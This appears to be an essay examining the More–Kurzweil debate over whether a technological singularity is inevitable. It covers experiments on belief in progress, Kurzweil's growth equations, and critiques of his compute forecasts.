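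More called the Surge "a highly likely scenario" but did not see it as inevitable. He said it would take "vast amounts of hard work", determination, wisdom and luck. Biological warfare might destroy the human race first, or people might turn against change for the sake of stability. He thought the posthuman Singularity would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century. Since he would then be in his eighties or nineties, he hoped he was too pessimistic.

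More would not give a single date for the transition. As in 1998, he thought that forecasters looked only at the technology and overlooked how slowly organisations change. While advising businesses, he had seen many firms fail with software for managing customer relations, even though the software worked, because they had planned badly or had not changed their employees' incentives. Obstacles like these might delay the transition by two years or by twenty, and he had no way to model them. He doubted that the transition could be dated, or that it was inevitable, partly because technology changes the world only when people adopt it, and people can be slow or can refuse.

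### The argument about a "Future Rapture"

More began his postscript by noting that religious belief is nearly universal. He took this to show that people attach themselves, "without rational thought", to beliefs that promise salvation or paradise. In the West, he wrote, millions of Christians are drawn to the idea of sudden salvation in a rapture. He feared that people could easily come to see the singularity in the same way.

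Max More feared that many otherwise rational people might come to see the singularity as a form of salvation and conclude that they need take no responsibility for the future. He thought this more likely if they believed it would happen at a specific point in time, and even more likely if they believed it was "an inevitable result of the work of others". He called such people Passive Singularitarians. He liked Vinge's thinking but worried that phrases such as the one about throwing away all the previous rules came "dangerously close to encouraging a belief in a Future Rapture".

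More's only evidence was that he saw "a distressing number" of people who hoped to live much longer than usual but apparently did not exercise or eat healthily, and who trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. He did not count them or compare them with anyone else, and many people who have never heard of the singularity also avoid exercise.

The example is still a good one because these people were acting against their own hopes. Suppose a cure for ageing will arrive when a man is somewhere between 76 and 95, with each of those twenty ages equally likely. If he dies at 80, he has a 25% chance of living to see it. If exercise keeps him alive until 84, he has a 45% chance. Someone who believes in the cure therefore has more reason to exercise than someone who doesn't. Neglecting his health makes sense only if he is sure that the cure will come well before he would die anyway, and that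 it will repair the damage. Predicting a firm date can therefore do harm even if the date turns out to be roughly right.

More objected to people who left the work to others, not to people who changed their plans because of a forecast. He pointed out that someone who expects the old economy to last another fifty years should save and let the returns build up, whereas someone who expects the transition within twenty-five might reasonably spend more now.

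More conceded that giving up responsibility in this way is "not inherent in the Singularity concept", but he called the concept an "attractor" for people who treat it like that. Taken literally, this means that the idea attracts people who are already passive rather than making active people passive. Either process would produce a movement with many passive members, so an observer could not easily tell which had occurred. But if the idea makes people passive, describing it more carefully should help, while if it only attracts passive people, they will take their hopes elsewhere. More seems to have believed that both would happen, since he also feared for people who were "otherwise rational". The one benefit he could think of was that passive people might give up beliefs that were much more unreasonable for this one.

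### Likely or inevitable

Kurzweil said he shared More's antipathy to passive believers. He wrote that technology can do harm as well as good and might go badly wrong on the way to the singularity, so people needed to keep their "eye on the ethical ball".

Kurzweil did not accept that progress could be stopped. He said that two world wars, the Cold War and many economic upheavals had not affected the underlying trends at all, and he offered equations to explain why. He also argued that the ethos of progress was so deep in modern civilisation that halting it was "essentially impossible". He compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river that the water flows around.

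More replied that he had never thought a revolt against technology was likely to succeed everywhere. He wanted to challenge the idea that progress is "inevitable rather than simply highly likely". He later included this distinction in his account of transhumanist beliefs in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. He admitted that the distinction may seem unimportant to someone who studies overall trends, but it matters to the people whom progress leaves behind. He mentioned a woman who dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her medical attention, a dissident executed for speaking out, and a patient who dies of nerve degeneration because religious conservatives have halted stem cell research. Such setbacks are likely to be temporary and local, he wrote, "but no less real and potentially deadly for many". Writing five months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he added that nobody could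 rule out a wider and longer setback, perhaps from a terrorist attack with an infectious disease.

Death rates support More's warning. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases of old age. If technology is going to end such deaths, as both men believed, a delay of twenty years rather than two would mean hundreds of millions more deaths, though the difference would hardly be visible on a chart of technological progress over several centuries.

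In his last reply Kurzweil strongly agreed that local setbacks are real and can kill, but he kept his comparison with the river. He wrote that people who still plough with oxen have not slowed down Intel. He thought the American dispute over stem cells had sped up work on turning one type of cell into another, which would make embryos unnecessary. He was partly right, since in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. But that did not help the patients More was writing about, who died in the meantime.

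### Where the longing for salvation comes from

In one reply, Kurzweil suggested that the longing for salvation is not necessarily irrational, and that perhaps people have it "precisely to anticipate the Singularity". If so, he wrote, irrational belief systems had hijacked the singularity, not the other way round.

More was not sure how to take this. It seemed to imply that somebody or something had deliberately given people the longing, and he saw no evidence that anyone had designed human beings. His more ordinary explanation was that people want to understand and solve problems, and when they feel helpless, they often want to believe in a higher power that can solve the problem for them. His examples of higher powers were a tax accountant, a car mechanic, a government and a god. He did not think the longing was irrational in itself, but he thought it became irrational when people took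 unfounded stories as literal facts.

Kurzweil agreed that people had evolved and that nobody had designed them. He now called the longing "a useful survival tool" for a species that can extend its own abilities. He also said it reflected humanity's position at the cutting edge of evolution, as the species that would lead the universe to turn its "dumb matter" into intelligent patterns.

The claim about survival is a reasonable hypothesis, although he gave no evidence for it. People who were dissatisfied with their limits may have invented more and left more descendants. But natural selection favours traits that helped our ancestors, and it can't prepare a species for something that hasn't happened yet. If the longing for salvation evolved because it was useful, that gives no reason to expect salvation from a machine or any other source. More's explanation also fits his warning better, because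 if people turn to higher powers when they feel helpless, the singularity will appeal most to those who think they can do nothing about the future.

### The idle argument

More and Kurzweil both wanted believers to act, but Kurzweil also held that nobody could stop progress. Ancient philosophers argued about whether two beliefs like these can go together. The Stoics taught that everything happens by fate, and their critics answered with the "idle argument", which Cicero, in *de Fato*, discussed in 44 BC. It runs as follows:

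1. If it is your fate to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
4. There is therefore no point in calling a doctor.

Anyone who accepted this argument would never do anything, which is how it got its name. By the same reasoning, someone who believes the singularity is inevitable would see no point in working on it.

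Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, replied that the first step is often false, because some events are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, he must still sleep with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must still have an opponent. Likewise, you may be fated to call the doctor and to recover because you did.

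This makes Kurzweil's position consistent. He thought nobody could halt progress because so many people would keep working on it, and he did not think it would continue if they all stopped. His claim was also weaker than "essentially impossible" suggests. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), a public question session held that June, someone asked whether a nuclear war could prevent the singularity. Kurzweil answered that only "a total disaster" could stop the process, "which is possible, but I think unlikely". He was therefore claiming that the singularity was inevitable only under certain conditions, and he and More still differed over how likely those conditions were to hold.

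But Chrysippus's reply does not answer More's worry, because More was writing about people who rely on "the work of others". The patient in the idle argument has to call the doctor himself. If many thousands of engineers and biologists bring about the singularity, however, it will come whether or not any one believer helps. He can accept everything Chrysippus said about fate and still do nothing, like a citizen who doesn't vote because millions of other people will.

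Such a believer still has reasons to act. He has to look after his health if he wants to be alive when the singularity comes, and he may be able to affect whether it goes well. Kurzweil gave the second reason when he wrote about ethics, but it fits awkwardly with his image of technology as a river that flows around every ethical and legal obstacle. If that image is right, it is unclear what people who care about ethics can achieve. His own examples suggest that people who can't stop a technology may still be able to choose a safer version of it or develop the defence first. On his account, the dispute over stem cells changed which methods scientists pursued, and in the June chat he said that antiviral technologies would have to arrive in time to deal with engineered diseases. His position is therefore consistent if he gives up the idea that obstacles make no difference.

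Kurzweil gave people little guidance on what to do. In the chat, a programmer asked how someone like him could help. Kurzweil replied that the singularity would emerge from thousands of smaller advances, and named several fields of research. Yudkowsky asked what Kurzweil would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil said that the threshold was not so clear-cut and suggested "Respect your elders".

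A few days later Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the singularity and met any suggestion of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had just defended Kurzweil, saying that he was helping people understand the singularity, partly to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky's complaint was specifically about Kurzweil's passivity towards the singularity, since Kurzweil had spent decades inventing things.

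### Experiments on control and belief in progress

Psychologists have tested an idea close to More's remark that helpless people look for a higher power. *Start making sense* (Rutjens, 2012), a doctoral thesis from the University of Amsterdam, describes four experiments by Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt. The researchers expected people who felt a lack of control to believe more strongly in progress, because progress implies that things will eventually be under control.

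In one experiment, 155 people gave three reasons why the future is controllable or three reasons why it is not. Half of them then read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion, the other half read an attack on the Dutch railways, and everyone rated their essay's author on a nine-point scale. People who had argued that the future is uncontrollable rated the critic of progress lower than people who had argued that it is controllable, 4.06 against 5.01. The two groups rated the critic of the railways almost the same, 4.61 and 4.71, so feeling powerless had not made people more hostile to critics in general.

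In another experiment, 43 people drew lines on graphs to show how they expected the world to change by 2100. The lines could rise by up to about 18 millimetres. People who had just recalled a bad event they could not control drew technology rising by 17.8 millimetres on average, compared with 14.1 for people who had recalled one they could control. For moral progress, the figures were 6.8 and 1.1.

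The researchers also compared 25 students on an aeroplane with 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more in progress (4.13 against 3.41 on a seven-point scale). Their religious beliefs were no stronger, and none of the 43 students considered themselves religious. Rutjens suggests that belief in progress may do for secular people what belief in God does for others. But the students weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

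Fear of death may have a similar effect. In *Things will get better*, Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2009) found that people who had been thinking about their own death disagreed more with an essay that called progress an illusion. This fits More's claim that hope for progress can draw on the same longing as hope for salvation.

A later study cast doubt on the theory behind the Amsterdam experiments on control. The theory grew out of an earlier finding that people believe more in a controlling God when something threatens their sense of control. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the earlier experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, and the threat did not increase belief in God. They did not test belief in progress, but their sample was more than five times as large as any in the Amsterdam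 experiments, so the Amsterdam results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

### Does belief in progress make people do less?

More's main claim was that believing in the singularity could make people passive. Meijers and Rutjens ran four experiments to test whether trust in science makes people less willing to protect the environment. Rutjens included the experiments in the thesis, and the published version is *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014).

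The researchers wrote two fake newspaper articles. One reported that science was advancing rapidly against disease and climate change, with inventions such as electric cars and floating cities. The other reported that science was making progress, but often too slowly to solve urgent problems. Among 102 people, those who read the optimistic article felt that life was less random, scoring 3.49 on a seven-point scale, against 4.01 for those who read the other article. In a separate experiment with 106 people, those who unscrambled sentences about disorder then expressed greener attitudes and intentions than those who unscrambled sentences about order, scoring 5.35 against 4.97.

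A third experiment, with 41 students, connected the two steps. Readers of the optimistic article scored lower on green attitudes, 5.15 against 5.95. They also chose fewer organic products on an imaginary shopping trip, 1.95 out of six against 3.10, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

In the last experiment, 84 people imagined running a polluting factory and decided how much of the time to run expensive filters. Half of them first recalled an event they had fully controlled.

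| Average share of the time for which people ran the filters | Read that science is advancing rapidly | Read that science is often too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Had not recalled an event they controlled | 70% | 83% |
| Had first recalled an event they controlled | 76% | 72% |

People who read the optimistic article made less effort only if they had not just remembered being in control. A simpler explanation for the other results is that people might sensibly conclude that their own efforts are less necessary if scientists are about to solve climate change. But remembering a personal success does not change how much help the climate needs, so this explanation would not predict the bottom row of the table. Meijers and Rutjens conclude that people act partly to restore a sense of order, and that trust in science can satisfy this need without action. With about 21 people in each cell, the result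 is only suggestive.

These experiments come closest to More's case, because the optimistic article told readers that other people's work was solving their problem. But most of the participants were young women, and they made imaginary choices a few minutes after reading an article, whereas More worried about convictions people hold for years. Every group read an article, so it is unclear whether the optimistic one made people lazier or the sceptical one made them try harder. Neither article claimed that progress was inevitable.

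In *Lay theories of moral progress*, Lewry, Asifriyaz and Lombrozo asked American adults how far they agreed with statements such as "Moral progress is inevitable", and with statements that progress depends on what people do. Each participant then named a recent moral setback and chose how much of an imaginary $20 to give to a charity working against it. Among 145 people, donations were about $2.48 higher for each extra point of belief in human action, on a seven-point scale. They were $0.58 higher for each extra point on the scale that included inevitability, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

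In a pilot test, agreement with one set of statements was almost unrelated to agreement with the other. People could think that progress was bound to happen and also that it depended on human effort, the combination Chrysippus defended. This counts against the simple idea that believing in inevitability makes people passive. It is weaker evidence against More's own claim, because the scale did not mention the work of others. The study also shows only a correlation between certain beliefs and intentions, and it concerns moral progress rather than superintelligence.

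More had also blamed specific dates. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment with 2,440 American adults by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told some participants that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, some by 2030 and some by 2060. A nearer date generally did not increase people's concern or their support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. So a date in a survey seems to have little effect by itself. But the participants read about a threat to jobs, while More was thinking of people whose hopes depended on a rescue.

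Optimism about AI can also change which actions people favour without reducing their wish for action. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of 2,142 Americans good news about AI's effects on the environment. Support for regulating AI companies fell by about 4 points on a 200-point scale, which could have been chance. Support for subsidising heating and cooling systems that use AI rose by about 15 points, a much clearer result. Like More's longevity advocates, these people put their hopes in a technology, but they were also more supportive of government spending on it.

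Intentions are an uncertain guide to actions. Lewry and Lombrozo (2025), in *Do our theories of moral progress predict whether we vote?*, questioned 356 Americans a week before the 2024 presidential election and 287 of them again the day after. People who believed more strongly that human action drives moral progress intended more strongly to vote, but they were not clearly more likely to report voting. Because 86% said they had voted, the study had few non-voters to compare and may have missed a real effect.

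Believing that voting is effective, however, was associated with having voted. Each extra point on a six-point scale roughly doubled the odds that a person had voted, though people who had just voted may also have wanted to think it was worthwhile. If belief in the singularity works similarly, whether believers think they can affect progress matters more than whether they think it is unstoppable. The programmer who asked Kurzweil how to help already wanted to do something, but received only a list of research fields.

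## Ray Kurzweil's growth equations as an argument for inevitability

When Kurzweil told Max More in 2002 that nobody could halt progress, he was arguing from mathematics as well as history. In his law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil claims that technology grows exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Potters' furnaces made smelting possible, and engineers now use computers to design computers. Their dialogue includes Kurzweil's equations for this process and a curve he fitted to a century of calculating machines. More called this the most persuasive trend analysis ever developed, but he did not accept its "mathematical inevitability", because history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of arguments that something must happen, at least those that included a date.

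### From better tools to exponential growth

Kurzweil used three quantities. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *t* is time. He made two assumptions:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *aW*, where *a* is a constant.
2. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, so d*W*/d*t* = *bV*, where d*W*/d*t* is the speed at which knowledge is growing.

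Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, with *k* = *ab*. Knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge people already have, as money does at compound interest. The solution is *W* = *W*₀ exp(*kt*), where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start and exp(*x*) means 2.718… raised to the power *x*. If *k* is 0.35 per year, knowledge doubles about every two years, and so does computing power.

Kurzweil's data rose faster than this. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002. To explain the change he added *N*, the money people spend on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially too, so *N* = exp(*nt*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing power that people buy, *N* × *V*, which gives d*W*/d*t* = *k* exp(*nt*) *W*. Dividing by *W* and integrating from the start to time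 *t* gives:

ln(*W*/*W*₀) = (*k*/*n*)(exp(*nt*) − 1)

Knowledge is therefore *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*n*)(exp(*nt*) − 1)]. Mathematicians call this a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil printed a different solution in the dialogue. Without its constants, it has the form (2ᵗ)ᵗ. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to exp(*kt*²), which grows much more slowly than a double exponential. At *t* = 10, for instance, *t*² is only 100, while exp(*t*) has passed 22,000. The slip does not affect his forecasts, because he took those from a curve fitted directly to the data, and that curve is a true double exponential:

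calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the formula gives one calculation every 28 hours or so, and for 2000 it gives 2.5 billion a second.

### When growth becomes infinite

Neither kind of exponential ever becomes infinite, so both are compatible with More's Surge, as Kurzweil told him. A singularity in the mathematical sense requires faster growth. Hans Moravec suggested in 1999 that Kurzweil's first assumption was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, if a better sorting method halves the work a computer has to do and a better circuit doubles its speed, the computer can sort four times as fast with both. If computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, the equations reach infinity at a definite date.

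The two men agreed that this was too optimistic, but Kurzweil found that a milder assumption leads to the same result. Suppose that spending on computers and the computing power each dollar buys both rise in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power is then proportional to *W*², and so is the rate at which knowledge grows. Leaving out the constants, d*W*/d*t* = *W*². If *W* starts at 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*). Knowledge reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5, 4 at *t* = 0.75 and 8 at *t* = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and knowledge becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

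Moravec noticed that growth changes from exponential to a singularity somewhere between *W* and *W*². For powers of *W*, any exponent greater than 1 produces a singularity, as three examples starting from *W* = 1 show.

| Speed at which knowledge grows | Knowledge at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|
| *W* to the power 0.9 | 1,024 |
| *W* | about 22,000 |
| *W* to the power 1.1 | infinite |

Nobody can measure the world's knowledge well enough to tell an exponent of 0.9 from one of 1.1. Kurzweil concluded that the difference between a "wall" and a "surge" comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". Since he could not picture infinite computing, he assumed that the formulas stop applying just before they reach it.

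A limit has an equally large effect. Suppose growth slows as knowledge approaches a ceiling, say 10, so that d*W*/d*t* = *W*²(1 − *W*/10).

| Knowledge reaches | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *t* = 0.50 | *t* = 0.58 |
| 5 | *t* = 0.80 | *t* = 1.02 |
| 9 | *t* = 0.89 | *t* = 1.33 |
| 10 | *t* = 0.90 | never |

One curve goes to infinity and the other levels off, but someone living through the early part would find them hard to tell apart. On the curve that levels off, even the percentage rate of growth keeps rising until knowledge is halfway to its limit, so an observer at that point would have seen only acceleration.

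The human population once followed an equation of this type. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains that in the best fit, growth was roughly proportional to the square of the population, which is the *W*² equation with people in place of knowledge. The curve reached an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

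Von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat" and stop the population from growing to infinity, as Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Even so, his curve matched the population well for decades, and Willms notes that in 1994 the population was still ahead of it. The science writer Adam Becker, a critic of Kurzweil, reports in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) that the growth rate peaked at 2.2% a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023. The population therefore kept up with a formula for infinite growth for about thirty years after its growth rate began to fall.

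### Charts that always end at the present

An equation like von Foerster's gives a fixed date, but the writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2006 that Kurzweil's charts do not. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he discussed a chart on which Kurzweil plotted major events from the origin of life to the computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how long it took for the next to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them marks a time ten times shorter than the last. The points form a straight line heading towards the present.

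Kurzweil had stopped the line some decades short of the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening now. Kelly observed that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then. An axis marked 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago always has room for a few more events just before the day someone draws the chart. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later because people still thought they were living through a singularity, which he calls "an ongoing illusion".

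Becker suggests that the points fall on a line because people remember recent events in detail and distant ones patchily, so any list of milestones becomes denser towards the present. He also found that Kurzweil had left out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fits the pattern. Kurzweil argues in his defence that lists of milestones from fifteen different sources show the same trend. But if those sources are all modern, they share the bias Becker describes, and adding more of them will not remove it.

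In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that nobody can validly extend a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He said he had drawn his only to show that change had accelerated. He also agreed that an exponential curve looks the same at every point and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". But he argued that the level a curve has reached still matters. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve looked identical but the consequences were far greater.

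This is a good answer. Franklin's chart would have had the same shape as Kurzweil's, but a machine as powerful as a brain would have been more than two centuries away. But the answer makes the forecast depend on picking a level at which the world changes and correctly predicting when technology will reach it.

### A human brain for $1,000

In 2002, Kurzweil set the level at the computing power of a human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023.

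Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated how much computing power buyers of AI chips got per dollar. It measures this in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. In 2025 dollars, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. Dividing these figures by 16 or 8 gives the operations per second at 16-bit or 8-bit precision, two common levels.

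| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Early 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 8.8 × 10¹³ |
| 8-bit numbers | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil's forecast for about 2023 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | |

At 8-bit precision the forecast was nearly 300 times too high in early 2023, and at 16-bit precision nearly 600 times. The price of a single chip also shows that the forecast was far too high. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, an essay on the website of the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, gives the chip's speed as 989 trillion operations per second, or about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000.

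Kurzweil did not say how precise each calculation had to be, but his forecast fails under any reasonable choice. The gap would be wider at 32-bit precision, which Our World in Data uses in its chart of chip prices. Even if every bit-operation counted as a whole calculation, $1,000 in early 2023 would have bought one thirty-sixth of his figure. Allowing for inflation since 2002 narrows the gap by less than a factor of two. All these figures are peak speeds, and chips usually run slower in practice.

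Kurzweil's prediction missed because he added extra acceleration to the basic exponential. On his curve, the doubling time should have shrunk to about eleven months by 2023. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy the computing power Kurzweil estimated for a human brain, at 8-bit precision, around the end of 2037.

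The plain exponential has fitted the data much better. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in LifeArchitect's collection *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that the amount of computation available for the same price had risen 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months. He told the radio programme Science Friday in 2024 that the trend was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line on such a graph is an ordinary exponential, whereas the double exponential of 2002 would bend upwards.

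Some of his defenders still believe growth follows the faster curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that his trend persisted "essentially unabated" through 2023 and that recent estimates of two- or three-year doublings are a poor guide to the future. A shortfall of two or three factors of ten delays the machine by more than a decade. But his curve rises by more than twenty factors of ten between 1900 and 2023, so on a chart of the whole period the shortfall looks small and the paper's claim is easy to believe.

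Kurzweil could also reply that he had set the target too high. In his answer to Kelly, he estimated that the brain requires between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the top of the range to be cautious. By the end of 2025, $1,000 of hardware could exceed the bottom of that range at 8-bit precision. Becker thinks even the top may be far too low, because neurons do important work internally as well as at their connections. The same hardware can be ahead of schedule or decades behind, depending on which estimate is used.

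### Where 2029 and 2045 stand

In 2002 Kurzweil expected that in 2029 a machine would pass a valid Turing test by conversing so well that judges would take it for a person. He expected the singularity around 2045, and he has kept both dates. He now calls the 2029 milestone artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can match any human at anything. He recalls that when several hundred experts discussed his forecast at Stanford in 2000, about 80% agreed that such a machine would come but thought it would take a hundred years. In 2024 he told Science Friday that such a machine would probably arrive before 2029.

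With three years to go, Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 no longer looks extreme. But if it proves right, it will be for different reasons than he gave. In 2002 he said that researchers had a "specific game plan" for the software of intelligence, which was to work out how the brain operates, region by region, by 2029. Becker reports that the best non-invasive scans of living human brains were not appreciably sharper in 2024 than in 2000. The AI systems of the 2020s came instead from training large networks on enormous amounts of data. Their developers spent billions of dollars on the computing power they needed rather than waiting for it to cost $1,000. Kurzweil had allowed that there might be other routes, so this doesn't contradict him, but his curve accounts for little of the progress.

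The 2045 date depends more directly on hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument: Kurzweil extended the price trend, multiplied by world spending on computing, and guessed how much machine computation would disrupt human society. One step is that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, but at the rate Epoch AI measured, that will happen around 2041 at 8-bit precision. Kurzweil nevertheless called 2045 "a conservative estimate" in March 2025. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he repeated the date in a lecture that October and said intelligence would expand a millionfold by then.

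In early 2024 Kurzweil told an audience in Texas that diligent people would reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2029, meaning that medical progress would give them back a year of life for every year that passed. By March 2025 he had moved the date to 2032. Three years is a small slip for a forecast of this kind, but it matters to people who were counting on a cure for ageing, the group that More worried about.

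### S-curves and what comes after them

Becker's main objection is that every exponential trend ends. Bacteria multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil often illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double until they cover a pond, and Becker points out that the doubling then has to stop. Growth that slows as it nears a limit follows an S-shaped curve. The economist John Quiggin made much the same argument in a 2005 review, which he reposted as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026). He noted that if the trends of the time continued, transistors would be smaller than atoms within about fifteen years.

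Kurzweil has always accepted that growth in any single technology levels off. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published on Edge, he wrote that each technology follows an S-curve and that innovation turns a series of these curves into continuing exponential growth. Computing had already gone through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. As each approached its limit, the pressure to find a successor grew.

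Becker calls this cherry-picking and wishful thinking, because nothing guarantees that a successor will arrive on time. His best example is speed. For thousands of years nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse. Then trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets each took over from the one before, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour in 1969. Someone extending the trend in the 1960s would have had as good a series of S-curves as Kurzweil's, but the Apollo 10 record still stood more than half a century later, when Becker wrote.

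In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil wrote that transport stalled because people no longer needed to move so much once electronic communication served many of the same purposes. This may be partly true, but it weakens his general claim. If a technology stops improving when people want something else more, progress depends on demand as well as on tools, and demand for computing could weaken too.

The evidence on computing itself is mixed. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that carbon nanotube circuits would replace flat silicon chips, but they have not. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who helped invent the transistor design used in today's most advanced chips, told Becker that the cost of each transistor had risen in the most recent generations. Becker concludes that this kind of exponential growth is over. But Epoch AI's figures show that computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially. Nvidia's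 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Designers achieved much of this by specialising chips for the arithmetic that neural networks use, so growth continued as Kurzweil expected, but not through the technology he predicted.

### Harder problems and more researchers

Kurzweil's first equations leave out the growing research effort that Moore's law required. From 1971 to 2014, engineers increased the number of transistors on a chip about two-million-fold. Economists at Stanford and MIT found that sustaining this growth took eighteen times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the beginning. Becker therefore calls Moore's law an example of diminishing returns, not accelerating ones.

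In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) builds a wider argument on the same finding. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s fewer than one. He also argues, as More did about slow organisations, that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

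Thorstad's main targets are Chalmers and Bostrom. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. Kurzweil, by contrast, told an interviewer in October 2024 that self-improving AI would not cause a hard takeoff and that growth would be exponential. But Thorstad thinks even exponential growth in intelligence lacks support. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

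This last argument depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. No one knows which scale is right for intelligence, so the chess results support neither side.

The figures on research effort are more informative, because they can be put into Kurzweil's equation. If eighteen times the effort was needed after a two-million-fold improvement, each tenfold improvement made further progress about 1.6 times as hard. With a fixed number of researchers, knowledge would then grow at a rate proportional to *W* to the power 0.8, which is slower than exponential growth. But if computers do the research, and the amount they do grows in proportion to their power, the exponent rises to 1.8 and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time.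 Runaway growth requires only that each tenfold gain in computing produce more than 1.6 times as much useful research. So the diminishing returns in chip design that Becker and Thorstad both cite against the singularity are mild enough to be compatible with one.

For the economy as a whole they are far more severe. The same economists found that the United States must double its research effort every thirteen years to keep income per person growing steadily. At 2% growth a year, a tenfold rise in income would require nearly 500 times the research effort. A feedback loop could therefore produce runaway growth in computing and barely affect anything else for a long time. Quiggin noticed a small example in 2005. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia by sea, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day, though he could download many other books in minutes.

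Thorstad wrote that it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false. That is too strong now that AI systems do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. He is right that the difficulty lies in the problems and not in the researchers, but the supply of researchers could grow faster than the difficulty because machines can be copied. His point about bottlenecks still holds while people do much of the work. He also criticised Chalmers for inferring lasting growth from the single case of Turing, and anyone who projects the past few years of AI-assisted research across many rounds of self-improvement makes the same mistake.

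### The spending in the equations

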